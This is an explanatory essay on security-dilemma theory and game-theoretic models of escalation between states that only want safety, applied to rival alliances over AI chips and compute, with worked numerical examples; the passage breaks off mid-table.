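# Whether escalation needs hostile intent: closed alliances, compute access and AI arms races

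## What the question asks, and the ideas behind it

Competing states sometimes end up in arms races, rival blocs or wars that leave all of them worse off. Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about whether this requires hostile intent. Escalation means any step that raises the level of competition, from extra spending or tighter restrictions to sabotage and war. Some scholars think it begins with a state that wants to harm its rivals. Others think states can escalate out of fear, even if none of them wants to harm the others. The debate now bears on artificial intelligence (AI) because governments have come to treat the chips it depends on as a matter of national security.

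Suppose that state A worries about losing its supply of advanced AI chips in a war or an embargo. It signs agreements with the countries that make the chips and the machines for making them, and the partners promise to serve each other first and to keep the best hardware from outsiders. A thinks of this as insurance. State B, an outsider, sees its own supply shrink and concludes that A means to cripple it. So B stops exporting minerals that A's chipmakers need and invests heavily in its own factories. Officials in A then cite B's retaliation as proof of the hostility they had suspected, and they tighten the agreements. The sequence of events would look the same whether neither government wished the other any harm or A had wanted to cripple B from the start and used "insurance" as a cover story.

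A and B are competing over compute, the advanced chips and data centres that train and run AI models. A country with more compute can train larger models and run more copies of them. Few states control the supply, because a handful of firms dominate each stage of production. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. A new factory costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to build, so a state that loses access cannot quickly replace the lost supply, and a few governments acting together can shut a rival out. An exclusive club is a group of states that shares a benefit among its members and withholds it from everyone else. The idea is topical because of Pax Silica, a US-led grouping on AI and chip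 supply chains, and the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China has promoted.

### What would settle it

Hostile intent here means a state's wish to take something from a rival, or to weaken it, even when the state is already secure. Such a state is greedy, a word that Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, prefers to "expansionist" or "aggressive" because those terms don't distinguish expansion out of greed from expansion out of fear for security. A security seeker would leave its rival alone if it were sure of being left alone. On these definitions, a state that cuts off a rival's chip supply purely out of fear is not hostile, even if it harms the rival.

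The claim that escalation *needs* hostile intent means that every case of escalation involves at least one greedy actor. One sound mechanism that leads two security seekers into a race, or one clear case of this happening, is enough to refute it.

Showing that escalation doesn't need hostile intent leaves open how often it happens without it. The political scientist Andrew Kydd, who built formal models of the problem, concluded that tragic conflicts between security seekers are probably a small share of the conflicts we observe, and a smaller one as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, reply that his result comes from a model in which the rivals meet only once. When rivals meet repeatedly, such conflict can remain quite likely even as the chance of misreading any single action shrinks towards zero. Whatever the frequency,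 an outsider may be unable to tell whether a particular rivalry is between security seekers.

The story of A and B fits at least four situations.

Escalation can happen even when neither side is hostile and neither has misjudged the other. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, describes a state that knows its precautions will threaten others and expects a hostile response, but goes ahead because it sees no other way to be safe. In this version, A knows that its agreements threaten B.

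Escalation can also happen because one side is hostile. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, thinks the step-by-step rise in tension between Japan and the United States through the 1930s mostly revealed an existing conflict, although it looks like two countries frightening each other. In his view, Japan would risk defeat rather than give up its dominance of China, which the United States was willing to fight to prevent.

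Another possibility is that neither state is hostile, but each believes the other is. As American troops advanced towards the Chinese border in Korea in 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that China would not intervene because the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, Jervis writes, American leaders could see no reason for it to feel threatened, so they attributed the intervention to unremitting hostility. Officials in A reason the same way about B's minerals.

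Finally, aims can turn hostile during the rivalry. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, pointed out that leaders cannot bind their successors, or even themselves, to today's modest goals. The rivalry itself can help change those goals. Once two states have committed money and prestige to a dispute, they lose more by backing down than they would have at the start, and a state that its rival has punished may come to want more than it did before. An observer who arrived late would find real hostile intent and might blame it for the whole escalation, including the early steps that happened without it.

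### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named the underlying problem the "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He started from groups that live alongside each other with no authority above them. Each has to worry about being attacked or dominated, so each gathers power to escape the power of the others. That makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst in turn. No group ever feels entirely safe, so they all keep gathering power, even if none of them wants more than safety.

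The British historian Herbert Butterfield reached a similar conclusion at about the same time, through psychology. Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, explain that his "irreducible dilemma" is leaders' inability to enter into the fear they inspire in others. They know that they mean no harm and cannot see how anyone could think otherwise. Butterfield thus attributes the problem to a failure of imagination, whereas Herz attributes it to the absence of a higher authority, which means that even two leaders who understood each other perfectly might still have to compete.

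Robert Jervis, the American political scientist who did most to develop the idea of the security dilemma, gave what became its standard definition. A security dilemma exists when much of what a state does to make itself safer leaves other states less safe. In private life, people can usually protect themselves without threatening others, for example by putting bars on their windows. Britain before the First World War needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy strong enough for that could also raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and isolate their colonies. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring anyone nearer to Berlin. He was right, but he left out the German colonies and merchant ships that Britain could seize in any quarrel.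 The severity of the dilemma depends partly on the offence-defence balance, meaning how much easier it is to attack than to defend.

Jervis also described something close to A's chip agreements. Countries that are not self-sufficient try to secure their wartime supplies, so even a state that is content with what it has may seek control of resources abroad. He thought this partly explained Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia. The motive would vanish if an international authority could guarantee access. Jervis listed this problem separately from the security dilemma, whereas Glaser treats it as an integral part of the dilemma. Glaser's reading seems better for chips, because A secures its supply by making B's less secure.

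Jervis wrote in 1976 that states seeking the ability to defend themselves get "too much and too little": too much because they can now attack, too little because others arm in response. Glaser noticed that this explains why a state ends up less safe than it was just after its own build-up, but not why it ends up less safe than before the build-up. If B only matches A's build-up, both could be as safe as they were at the start, though poorer.

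A change in what B believes about A can leave A worse off than at the start. Glaser finds the older account inadequate here too. If a frightened state and a greedy one would both have armed, B learns nothing new from A's arming and has no good reason to think worse of A. B can rationally grow more suspicious only if it sees some chance that A already felt safe, because A's arming then looks like more than a precaution.

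### Two models, two opposite policies

Jervis contrasted two accounts of conflict in his 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, summarize both. In the spiral model, a state punishes or threatens its rival, believing this will improve the rival's behaviour. The rival becomes frightened or angry and acts more aggressively. The first state decides that its punishment was too mild and adds to it, so two countries with only minor differences can end up at war. In the deterrence model, the mistake is a concession. The rival takes it for weakness and demands more, and when the conceding state finally decides to stand firm, the rival no longer believes its warnings.

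The usual examples are the years before 1914 for the spiral and the Munich agreement of 1938 for deterrence, but both are imperfect. Jervis thought that European governments before 1914 may have judged one another's intentions fairly accurately, and that war with Hitler would have come even if all sides had read one another correctly.

Once B has cut off the minerals, the two models give A opposite advice about the same behaviour. If the spiral model applies, A should ease off, perhaps by offering B an assured supply of chips, because more pressure will confirm B's fears. If the deterrence model applies, A should hold firm or tighten, because any easing will teach B that retaliation works. A similar disagreement followed Israel's limited strike on an Iranian air base in April 2024. Many of Israel's allies were relieved that it had avoided a wider war, while a hard-line Israeli minister called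 the strike "weak". Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2024) uses the episode to introduce the two models.

Jervis concluded that the two camps disagree about what the rival wants rather than about theory. Someone who thinks the rival is a security seeker will recommend conciliation, while someone who thinks it is greedy will recommend firmness. Each would probably switch if persuaded that the other was right about the rival.

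The deterrence model assumes more than a greedy rival. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, lists its other premises: the two sides share few interests, the rival knows that the defender is not greedy, it reads concessions as weakness, and a retreat on one issue damages the defender's credibility on all the others. He also describes a kind of state that neither the deterrence model nor the spiral model covers, one that is both greedy and insecure. Threats make such a state more afraid, and concessions may encourage it to demand more, so neither policy is safe.

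A also cannot settle the matter by watching B more closely. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Jervis (2001) argues that the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or from fear of loss, and that if behaviour revealed which, states would notice that they were in a security dilemma and try to get out of it. Even archives can leave the motive in doubt, because the answer depends on how far back one traces the reasons. The Soviet Union seems at first to have put missiles in Cuba in 1962 to protect Cuba and itself, which is a defensive motive. Later research indicates that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, also wanted them as leverage over West Berlin, which makes the motive offensive. But in Jervis's account, Khrushchev cared about Berlin largely because he wanted to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons and to prop up East Germany, which are defensive aims.

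Jervis thought that when leaders have to guess at another state's intentions, they overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, because people who mean well assume that others can see it. He quotes Richard Perle, then a US Senate aide and later an assistant secretary of defense, who advised building up arms when in doubt about Soviet intentions. Perle reasoned that the country would need the weapons if the Soviets were aggressive, and would only have wasted money if they were not. His argument leaves out the possibility that the build-up might itself frighten the Soviets. Jervis based his view on selected cases, however, and he warned that historians study conflicts far more than peaceful relations, so nobody knows how accurately states that get along perceive each other.

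### Two games

Jervis used two games from game theory to distinguish fear from greed more exactly. In each game, states A and B each either hold back or escalate. The numbers below are A's payoffs and follow the set-up in Acemoglu and Wolitzky. B's payoffs are the mirror image.

The stag hunt is named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any one of them can leave and catch a rabbit alone.

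| Stag hunt | B holds back | B escalates |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 1 | −1 |
| **A escalates** | 0.5 | 0 |

A does best by matching B, whether B holds back or escalates. Both sides prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, but it can still fail because each has to guess what the other will do, and holding back alone is the worst outcome. Talking about this worry can make it worse, because if A says it doubts B, B has a reason to doubt A.

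In the prisoner's dilemma one number is different, the payoff for escalating against a rival that has held back.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B escalates |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 1 | −1 |
| **A escalates** | 1.5 | 0 |

Now each side does better by escalating, whatever the other does. Both end up with 0, when they could have had 1 if both had held back. In a single round, reassurance doesn't help, because A would escalate even if it fully trusted B to hold back. Restraint can become sensible only if the game goes on indefinitely, because each side then has future cooperation to lose.

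Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model roughly treats security seekers as playing the stag hunt and greedy states as playing the prisoner's dilemma. In practice it can be hard to tell which game a state is in, even from its own papers. In 1903 a British officer, W. G. Nicholson, wrote a memorandum on whether to build a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. He reasoned that Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built, while Russia would gain an offensive one if it alone built. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have wasted its money, but he thought this was better than letting Russia build alone, so Britain should build. Jervis, who reprints the passage, points out that Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build. Without that outcome, the top left-hand box of the table, we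 can't tell whether Britain wanted an advantage over Russia or only feared being left behind.

The payoffs can also depend on the opponent. Glaser notes that a pure security seeker facing a greedy rival may see a use for expansion that would not otherwise interest it, because a weaker rival is less dangerous. Its preferences then become those of the prisoner's dilemma, even though it is not greedy itself. Some of his game-theorist colleagues objected that payoffs should stay fixed whoever the opponent is, and he accepted that a more adequate treatment needs a game with several rounds.

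## Fear of a rival that might be hostile

A security seeker in the stag hunt has to allow for the chance that its rival is greedy and playing the prisoner's dilemma. Acemoglu and Wolitzky model this doubt with two states, A and B, that each choose once, at the same time. Each state knows whether it is a security seeker or greedy, but doesn't know its rival's type. A greedy state always escalates.

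Mutual restraint is worth 1 to a security seeker, and mutual escalation is worth 0. If the state escalates while its rival holds back, it gets g, the first-move advantage. g must be below 1, because otherwise the state would rather catch its rival off guard than live in peace. If it holds back while its rival escalates, it gets −l. Mistrust, μ, is the probability that the rival is greedy.

### How much mistrust peace can survive

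Suppose A is a security seeker and expects B to hold back unless B is greedy. If A holds back, it gets 1 with probability 1 − μ and −l with probability μ. If A escalates, it gets g with probability 1 − μ and otherwise 0. Holding back is therefore at least as good as escalating when

(1 − μ) − μl ≥ (1 − μ)g

or, with the terms rearranged,

(1 − μ)(1 − g) ≥ μl.

The left side is what A gains by holding back against a security seeker, weighted by the chance of facing one. The right side is what A loses by holding back against a greedy state, weighted in the same way. Solving for μ gives the highest level of mistrust at which restraint makes sense:

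μ ≤ (1 − g) / (1 − g + l).

In the stag hunt table above, g = 0.5 and l = 1, so the limit is 0.5/1.5, or 33%. If A thinks there is a 20% chance that B is greedy, holding back is worth 0.6 on average and escalating 0.4. At 40%, holding back is worth 0.2 and escalating 0.3, so A escalates.

Now let g be 0.9 and l be 2. The limit drops to 0.1/2.1, about 5%. A is no greedier than before, since it still prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome. But it gives up little by escalating against a peaceful rival and loses a lot by trusting a greedy one, so even a small doubt about its rival makes it escalate.

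A belief that the first country to build advanced AI will win everything lowers the limit in both ways. It raises g because getting there alone looks almost as good as mutual restraint, and it raises l because being left behind looks disastrous. If the prize seems so large that g passes 1, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, where trust no longer helps. A belief that the race itself is dangerous raises the limit. If mutual escalation in the first example were worth −0.5 instead of 0, with the other payoffs unchanged, the limit would rise from 33% to 50%, because A would lose less by holding back while its rival escalated.

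Both sides have to be under the limit. Suppose everyone knows that A is a security seeker, but A sees a 40% chance that B is greedy. A will escalate, and B knows this, so B will escalate too, even though it has no doubts about A's aims. Reassuring B about A's intentions would not help, because A is the one that needs reassurance.

Mistrust below the limit doesn't guarantee peace either. If each side expects the other to escalate, both do best by escalating, at any level of mistrust. Acemoglu and Wolitzky therefore find two possible outcomes below the limit, peace and conflict, and only conflict above it.

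### The possibility of hostility, and its presence

This derivation does not require B to be greedy. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that μ can be either the true probability that a state is greedy or just the probability its rival assigns to this, for whatever reason. With the first set of payoffs, two security seekers that each see a 40% chance of facing a greedy state will always escalate. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher, made the same point about people. In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) quote his remark that even "though the wicked were fewer than the righteous", people must suspect everyone because they cannot tell the two apart.

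Each side's belief that the other might be hostile still helps explain escalation. If both states knew that neither was greedy, μ would be zero and restraint would always be a reasonable choice. They could still escalate if each expected the other to, but it is hard to see why they would settle on the outcome they both like less.

If all states only seek security, it is hard to explain why rational governments keep fearing greedy ones. The fear is easier to explain if some states are greedy, or have been in the past. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that mistrust often comes from past conflict and can last a very long time. They cite research by Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon, who found that members of African ethnic groups that slave traders raided heavily are less trusting today. So a particular rivalry can escalate even if neither state is greedy, though the fear behind it may be reasonable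 only because a few other states are greedy or because people remember states that were.

### Why arming can frighten a rational rival

The one-shot model takes mistrust as given. *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (Kydd, 1997) examines how a rival's build-up should change that mistrust. Earlier accounts of spirals, such as Butterfield's, often relied on psychological bias, and Kydd asked whether suspicion could grow without it.

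In his model, each state receives private, possibly wrong intelligence about whether the other is greedy. A state is trusting if its intelligence is reassuring and fearful if it is alarming. Neither knows what the other has heard, so B is unsure both about A's aims and about how frightened A is. The states then decide whether to build weapons and whether to attack, and they get another chance to attack in a second round.

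The upward spiral occurs when trusting security seekers refrain from building and all the others build. Suppose B thinks A is equally likely to be any of 80 possible states, of which 20 are greedy, 30 are fearful security seekers and 30 are trusting security seekers. B's mistrust therefore starts at 25%. When A builds, B can rule out the 30 trusting security seekers. That leaves 20 greedy states out of 50, so B's mistrust rises to 40%. If restraint is possible only when mistrust is no higher than 33%, it was possible for B before A's build-up but no longer is.

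B has made no error. It allowed that A might be arming out of fear, which Butterfield's leaders could not bring themselves to do, and it still had good reason to become more suspicious. If A is in fact one of the 30 frightened states, B's suspicion is misplaced only through bad luck. If B had believed that every security seeker was frightened enough to arm, the build-up would not have ruled out any states, and B's mistrust would have stayed at 25%. The example puts numbers on Glaser's point about arming, which is also why Kydd's model includes uncertainty about A's fear as well as its aims.

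If A had not built, B would have concluded that A was a trusting security seeker, and B's mistrust would have fallen to zero. The same behaviour therefore makes both upward and downward spirals possible. Kydd found that weak states, and states that would lose much from racing and war, are especially likely to send this kind of signal.

The update can also widen the disagreement between two people who are watching the same events. Suppose two officials in B agree that half of all security seekers are frightened, but one starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that A is hostile and the other starts at 25%. After A's build-up, they are at 18% and 40%. The gap has grown from 15 points to 22, although both have reasoned correctly from identical evidence. Kydd calls this effect polarization. A growing split between hawks and doves in a government therefore isn't proof that either camp is ignoring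 the facts.

In his model, security seekers go to war only if they both suspect a rival and believe that striking first brings an advantage. Without that belief, a state that only wants safety can wait and see.

### How many conflicts are tragic

In his 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, Kydd concludes that tragic conflicts are a small share of all conflicts. In the relevant model, as Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe it, states receive information about each other's type and then play the one-shot security dilemma. A tragic spiral happens when security seekers escalate because the information was wrong.

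An example with invented figures shows why this should be rare. Suppose that one state in five is greedy, each intelligence report has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, and the payoffs give a limit of 33%. An alarming report raises a security seeker's mistrust from 20% to 69%, which is above the limit, so the state escalates. After a reassuring report, it holds back. Greedy states always escalate. In 1,000 rivalries, about 640 are between two security seekers, who both escalate only if both receive false alarms, which happens in about six cases. The other 360 involve at least one greedy state, and both sides escalate in about 328 of them. Tragic cases are therefore about 2% of the rivalries in which both sides escalate.

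The share of conflicts that are tragic depends on what counts as a conflict. In roughly 122 of the 640 rivalries between security seekers, at least one side receives a false alarm and escalates. If a single escalation counts as a conflict, 25% of conflicts are tragic. Cutting the error rate from 10% to 2% lowers this share to 7%.

The share of greedy states matters as well, though not in the obvious way:

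| Chance that a state is greedy | What a security seeker does after an alarming report | Tragic share, if both sides must escalate | Tragic share, if one side is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | escalates | 2% | 25% |
| 6% | escalates | 8% | 59% |
| 2% | holds back | 0% | 0% |

Tragic conflicts do not necessarily dominate when hardly any states are greedy, because a rational state discounts alarming reports, most of which are false. When only 2% of states are greedy, an alarming report raises mistrust to about 16%, well under the limit, and security seekers can ignore it. At about 6%, an alarm is still just convincing enough to act on, and most of the rivalries in which anyone escalates are between security seekers. Kydd's conclusion therefore seems well supported for conflicts in which both sides misjudge each other independently, but less so for first steps by one frightened state. Those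 first steps matter a good deal if the rival responds, as it can when the game has more than one round.

Kydd applied his theory to the origins of the Cold War and sided with the traditional view, in which a fairly trusting United States faced a Soviet Union that probably wanted to expand. The case gives the theory only modest support, because models of this kind allow many patterns of behaviour, depending on what the states want and believe. Finding one of those patterns in the archives doesn't rule out the others.

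### How a small chance of hostility spreads

The reassuring result in the last row of the table assumes only two kinds of state. In reality, security seekers differ in how readily they arm. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) showed that these differences can be enough to turn a tiny chance of hostility into a certain arms race.

In the model, two states each decide whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get a payoff of zero. A state that builds pays a cost that only it knows, and gains a little if the other side stays unarmed. A state that stays unarmed while the other builds suffers a large loss. Most states would prefer that neither side build, but those with very low costs build regardless of what the other side does.

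Suppose that states' costs of arming are spread evenly between 0 and 100, that arming alone brings a gain of 5, and that being caught unarmed brings a loss of 120. The 5% of states with costs below 5 will always arm. A state with a cost of 8 would stay unarmed if it were sure its rival would too, but it faces at least a 5% chance that its rival will arm. At 5%, staying unarmed brings an expected loss of 6 and arming an expected loss of only 3.25, so the state arms.

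The same calculation applies to every state with a cost below 10.75. The chance of meeting an armed rival is therefore about 11%, and at that risk, states with costs up to about 17 want to arm too. The share of states that want to arm keeps climbing, to 25%, 34%, 44%, 55%, 69% and 84%, until even the state with the highest cost decides to build. All of this happens in the reasoning of leaders who know that the other side is reasoning in the same way, before anyone has bought a weapon. Both states arm with certainty, although 95% of states would have preferred that neither did. Starting from 1% of states instead of 5% gives the same result.

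Baliga and Sjöström give the exact condition for this fear to spread to every state. For any cost of arming, the share of states with costs at or below it, multiplied by the loss from being caught unarmed, must be at least as large as that cost. The condition fails when states with low arming costs are rare enough, because a reluctant state can then reasonably bet on not meeting one.

Committed doves, states that would stay unarmed even if they were sure the rival was arming, can also stop the spread. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, work out how far fear spreads when such states exist. If the loss from being caught unarmed is 80 instead of 120, the fifth of states with arming costs above 80 will never arm, and the spread stops once 20% of states are arming, which is still four times the share that would have armed regardless.

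Kydd's model has no contagion because it has no types between greedy states and security seekers, and when greedy states are rare, security seekers have no reason to arm. Baliga and Sjöström's assumption that states differ gradually seems more realistic, but their result also requires leaders to follow a long chain of reasoning about each other's reasoning and to be very unsure of each other's costs. The contagion fails if each side has a fairly good idea of what arming would cost the other. It also fails if just one side's costs are public and high, provided that states which always arm are rare enough.

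The states that start the contagion need not be hostile. Baliga and Sjöström mention a leader who enjoys the prestige of nuclear weapons, or who wants to please an important domestic constituency by building a new weapons system. Such a government would arm whatever its rival did, without wanting to take anything from the rival or weaken it. The contagion therefore requires only the possibility that a rival would arm anyway, whether out of greed or for reasons like these.

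### What talk can achieve

If two states are about to arm only because each fears the other, they should be able to avoid it by talking. But every state, peaceful or not, wants its rival to stay unarmed, so every state would claim to be peaceful, and the claim therefore seems worthless.

Baliga and Sjöström found a way to avoid this. Before deciding whether to arm, each state sends a conciliatory or aggressive message, which is free to send and not binding. States with high costs of arming send the conciliatory message and mean it. States with very low costs send it too, because they hope to arm against a trusting rival. The states in between send the aggressive message, because they most want to match the other side and this message lets them predict what it will do. If both states send it, each learns that the other is tough but would accept mutual restraint, and neither arms. If only one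 sends it, both arm.

When both sides send conciliatory messages, the peaceful states hold back, at some risk that the other side is lying. They can accept this risk because the states between the most peaceful and the most aggressive have identified themselves. Fear of the most aggressive states had reached the most peaceful ones through these intermediate states, and it no longer spreads once they are identified.

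As states that always arm become rarer, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty towards zero, but it gets close to zero only when such states are very rare. In the example with a loss of 120, where 5% of states always arm, Baliga and Sjöström's equations imply that talk raises the chance that neither side arms from zero to about 43%. If the gain from arming alone is smaller, so that only 1% always arm, that chance rises to about 63%, and at 0.1% it is about 85%.

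Baliga and Sjöström illustrate the uses of talk with historical cases. Britain tried to prevent a naval race with Germany in 1912, and Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for the following year, but the Germans took a hard line. In 1935 Hitler agreed to limit his fleet to 35% of Britain's, with no intention of keeping the promise. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms agreements with it. Baliga and Sjöström could match these cases to the model's three kinds of state only because they knew how each one ended. The British in 1935 knew they might be misjudging Hitler and thought the risk worth taking, as the peaceful states in the model do.

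Talk cannot help when hostility is likely, because words alone will not then persuade a security seeker to trust its rival. It also fails when the first-move advantage is so large that a state would strike even if it expected its rival to hold back. Whether talk helps also depends on what the states are unsure about. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each state is unsure about the other's private costs, and a message can reveal something about them. Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, study states that are unsure whether military technology favours attack or defence, and find that in many such situations talking beforehand does not bring about cooperation.

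## Escalation between states that both want peace

Baliga and Sjöström's contagion starts with a few states that would arm whatever their rival did. Acharya and Ramsay left such states out of their model. Each side knows the other's preferences, and neither is greedy. They are unsure only whether military technology favours defence, which would put them in a stag hunt, or attack, which would put them in a prisoner's dilemma. Each state estimates this without seeing its rival's estimate, and the two estimates can differ slightly.

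Acharya and Ramsay assume that a bad enough estimate would convince a state that attacking is worthwhile. They also assume that escalating is the safer choice for a state that can't tell what its rival will do. They prove in Theorem 1, their main result, that under these assumptions the game has only one equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither state would want to change on its own. In that equilibrium, both states escalate whatever their estimates.

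This holds even when the evidence for defence is excellent. Each state can be certain that they are in a stag hunt and that the other is certain of it too. Acharya and Ramsay call a state trustworthy if it would answer restraint with restraint. Both states escalate even though each is certain that its rival is trustworthy in this sense.

### A chain of doubts

A state's choice depends on two quantities. One is w, what it saves by escalating if its rival escalates too. The other is b, what it gives up by escalating if its rival holds back. In a stag hunt, holding back makes sense only if the state's confidence that its rival will do the same is at least

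p = w / (w + b).

Doubling the payoffs in the stag hunt table above gives w = 2 and b = 1, so a state needs to be two-thirds sure that its rival will cooperate. This is equivalent to the earlier 33% limit on mistrust.

Suppose both states score the technology on a scale where positive numbers favour defence. Each thinks the true value is within 3 points of its own score, and that the other's score is equally likely to be anywhere in that same range. A state with a score below −3 is therefore certain that the technology favours attack, so it escalates.

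A state with a score slightly above −3 has to worry about meeting such a rival. It needs a score of at least −2 to be two-thirds sure that its rival's score is above −3, so every state below −2 escalates. Both states can work this out, so each now has to be two-thirds sure that its rival is above −2, which requires a score of at least −1. Repeating this reasoning raises the threshold to 0, then to 1, and so on without end. Each round raises it by (2p − 1)ξ, where p is the required certainty of two-thirds and ξ is the margin of 3 points.

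A state with a score of 10 is certain that defence has the advantage, that its rival knows this, and that its rival knows that it knows. Yet by the fourteenth round the bar has reached 11, so this state escalates too. More accurate estimates don't change the outcome. With a margin of 0.03 points instead of 3, the bar still passes 10 after about a thousand rounds.

A proof by contradiction is shorter than following the chain. Suppose there is a lowest score at which either state would hold back. A state with exactly that score thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival's score is lower, in which case the rival will escalate. The state is therefore at most 50% sure that its rival will hold back. It needs to be 67% sure, so it would not hold back at that score, and no such lowest score can exist.

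### How much the theorem proves

The argument fails if a state is willing to show restraint at less than even odds that its rival will do the same. Acharya and Ramsay give an example with w = 4 and b = 8, where a state needs to be only one-third sure that its rival will show restraint. A state at the lowest score then has more confidence than it needs, and mutual restraint becomes possible. The theorem therefore applies to states that have more to lose from misplaced trust than from needless suspicion.

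Escalation between states that both want peace also requires some possibility that technology will favor attack. If both governments could rule that out, and each knew that the other had, neither would be sure to escalate and the chain could not start.

This second assumption could be seen as bringing hostile intent back in, because when technology favours attack, each state in the model would rather attack a restrained rival than live in peace with it. If the motive is plunder, the states are greedy and only lacked an opportunity. But a security seeker could have the same preference if defeating its rival were the only reliable way to be safe from it, much as Glaser argued about security seekers that face a greedy rival. On that reading, the model shows that escalation can happen even when no state is greedy or suspects another of being so.

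It is harder to believe that governments reason this way. Acharya and Ramsay treat the endless chain as a metaphor for leaders' deep doubts about how their rivals see them. A government with a score of 10 would probably hold back, whereas one with a score near zero needs only two or three steps of reasoning to become afraid. The model seems most useful where the technology is new and experts disagree about whether it favours attack. Acharya and Ramsay think their assumptions fit the situation before the First World War but not before the Second, and they leave open how often such situations arise.

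Talking helps less here than in Baliga and Sjöström's model, where some states had a reason to admit that they were tough. Acharya and Ramsay's states differ only in their estimates of the same fact, and a state that intends to escalate will send whichever message is most likely to keep its rival from escalating. If only one state can send messages, no finite list of them produces cooperation. If both can choose between two messages, Acharya and Ramsay prove that talk fails when each state needs to be more than 87.5% sure that the other will cooperate. Their proof doesn't cover the two-thirds example, and they don't know whether a richer exchange of messages would work. They suspect that costly signals often would.

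### One misread action

Besides misjudging technology, rivals can misread each other's actions. Acemoglu and Wolitzky study such misreadings in a security dilemma with many rounds. Greedy states are again possible, but the interesting case is two security seekers that don't know each other's type. The states take turns going first, and in each round the second state responds to what it thinks the first one did. It has a small chance of mistaking restraint for escalation, but it never makes the opposite mistake.

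Peace is easier when states take turns, as long as errors are rare. A state that escalates first gains nothing, because its rival sees this and escalates too. With the stag hunt payoffs and a 5% chance of error, the state that goes first can hold back at mistrust levels up to 47%, compared with 33% when both act at once.

Suppose that A and B each start with 10% mistrust. A goes first and holds back, but B misreads this as escalation. Among 1,000 states in A's position, 100 would be greedy and would escalate. Of the other 900, B would misread 45 as escalating. B's mistrust therefore jumps to 100 out of 145, or 69%. B escalates in response, and escalates again in the next round, when it goes first.

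The outcome depends on whether A knows about B's mistake. If it does, A can see why B has turned hostile and has no reason to think worse of B, so it keeps holding back until B reads it correctly. One correct reading is enough to convince B that A isn't greedy, because greedy states never hold back. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that in this case the spiral ends and two security seekers eventually settle into peace, however unlucky they were at the start.

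If A doesn't know about the mistake, it sees only that B has escalated. This could mean that B is greedy, that B misread A in the first round, or that A has just misread B. Allowing for both chances of error, A's mistrust rises to 53%, which is above the limit, so A escalates when it next goes first. Either kind of A would have escalated by now, so B learns nothing from this and its mistrust stays at 69%. The two states then escalate in every later round, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky call a conflict trap. A single restrained action could end the trap if the other side read it correctly, but each side thinks the other is more likely than not to be greedy.

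The states are trapped only if A's mistrust stays above the limit after A has allowed for both possible errors. In this example, the two states must begin with mistrust of at least about 8% for that to happen. If they had begun at 5%, A's mistrust would have risen only to 35%, and A would have held back again in the third round. The trap also depends on the simplifying assumption that states care only about the current round. A leader who valued future peace might risk holding back.

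Better intelligence about what a rival is doing is therefore a separate remedy from better knowledge of what the rival thinks it saw. Schemes such as incident notification between Washington and Beijing are attractive mainly because they offer the second.

The United States and China had such a misunderstanding over Taiwan in 2022. American policy acknowledges China's claim to the island but tacitly guarantees the island's security. As Acemoglu and Wolitzky recount, the US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, said at that year's Shangri-La Dialogue, a security conference, that American policy had not changed but China's had. The Chinese defense minister, Wei Fenghe, blamed supporters of Taiwanese independence and "outside forces" for trying to change the status quo. When Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan that year, most Americans thought the visit was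 consistent with the status quo, while China saw it as a significant escalation.

If both governments were sincere, each would have mistaken the other's complaint for a pretext. But a government that was deliberately changing the status quo would also have blamed the other side, so the statements don't show whether they were sincere. The two countries also want different things for Taiwan, so they would have had a serious dispute even if they had understood each other perfectly.

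### Why rarer errors may not bring peace

The conflict trap is consistent with Kydd's claim that tragic conflicts are a small share of the total. In the example, A and B fall into the trap only if B misreads A's first action. If B reads it correctly, B permanently knows that A is not greedy and can forgive anything A later does by mistake. Traps therefore become rarer as errors become rarer.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky's reply to Kydd rests on another version of the game, in which each generation of leaders knows what the other side did last but not how the conflict began. Leaders who inherit a conflict know that an error may have started it, and such an error becomes more likely the longer the two sides have dealt with each other. After enough rounds, the conflict is very weak evidence that the rival is greedy. A security seeker then tries restraint again, and peace returns until one side misreads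 the other again.

When errors are rarer, conflicts in this cycle start less often but last longer, because leaders who think errors hardly ever happen see hostility as stronger evidence of greed. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's formulas give the following results for the same payoffs and 10% initial mistrust. A round counts as conflict if at least one side escalates.

| Chance of misreading restraint | Rounds from one fresh start to the next | Share of rounds in conflict, between two security seekers | Tragic share of all conflict |
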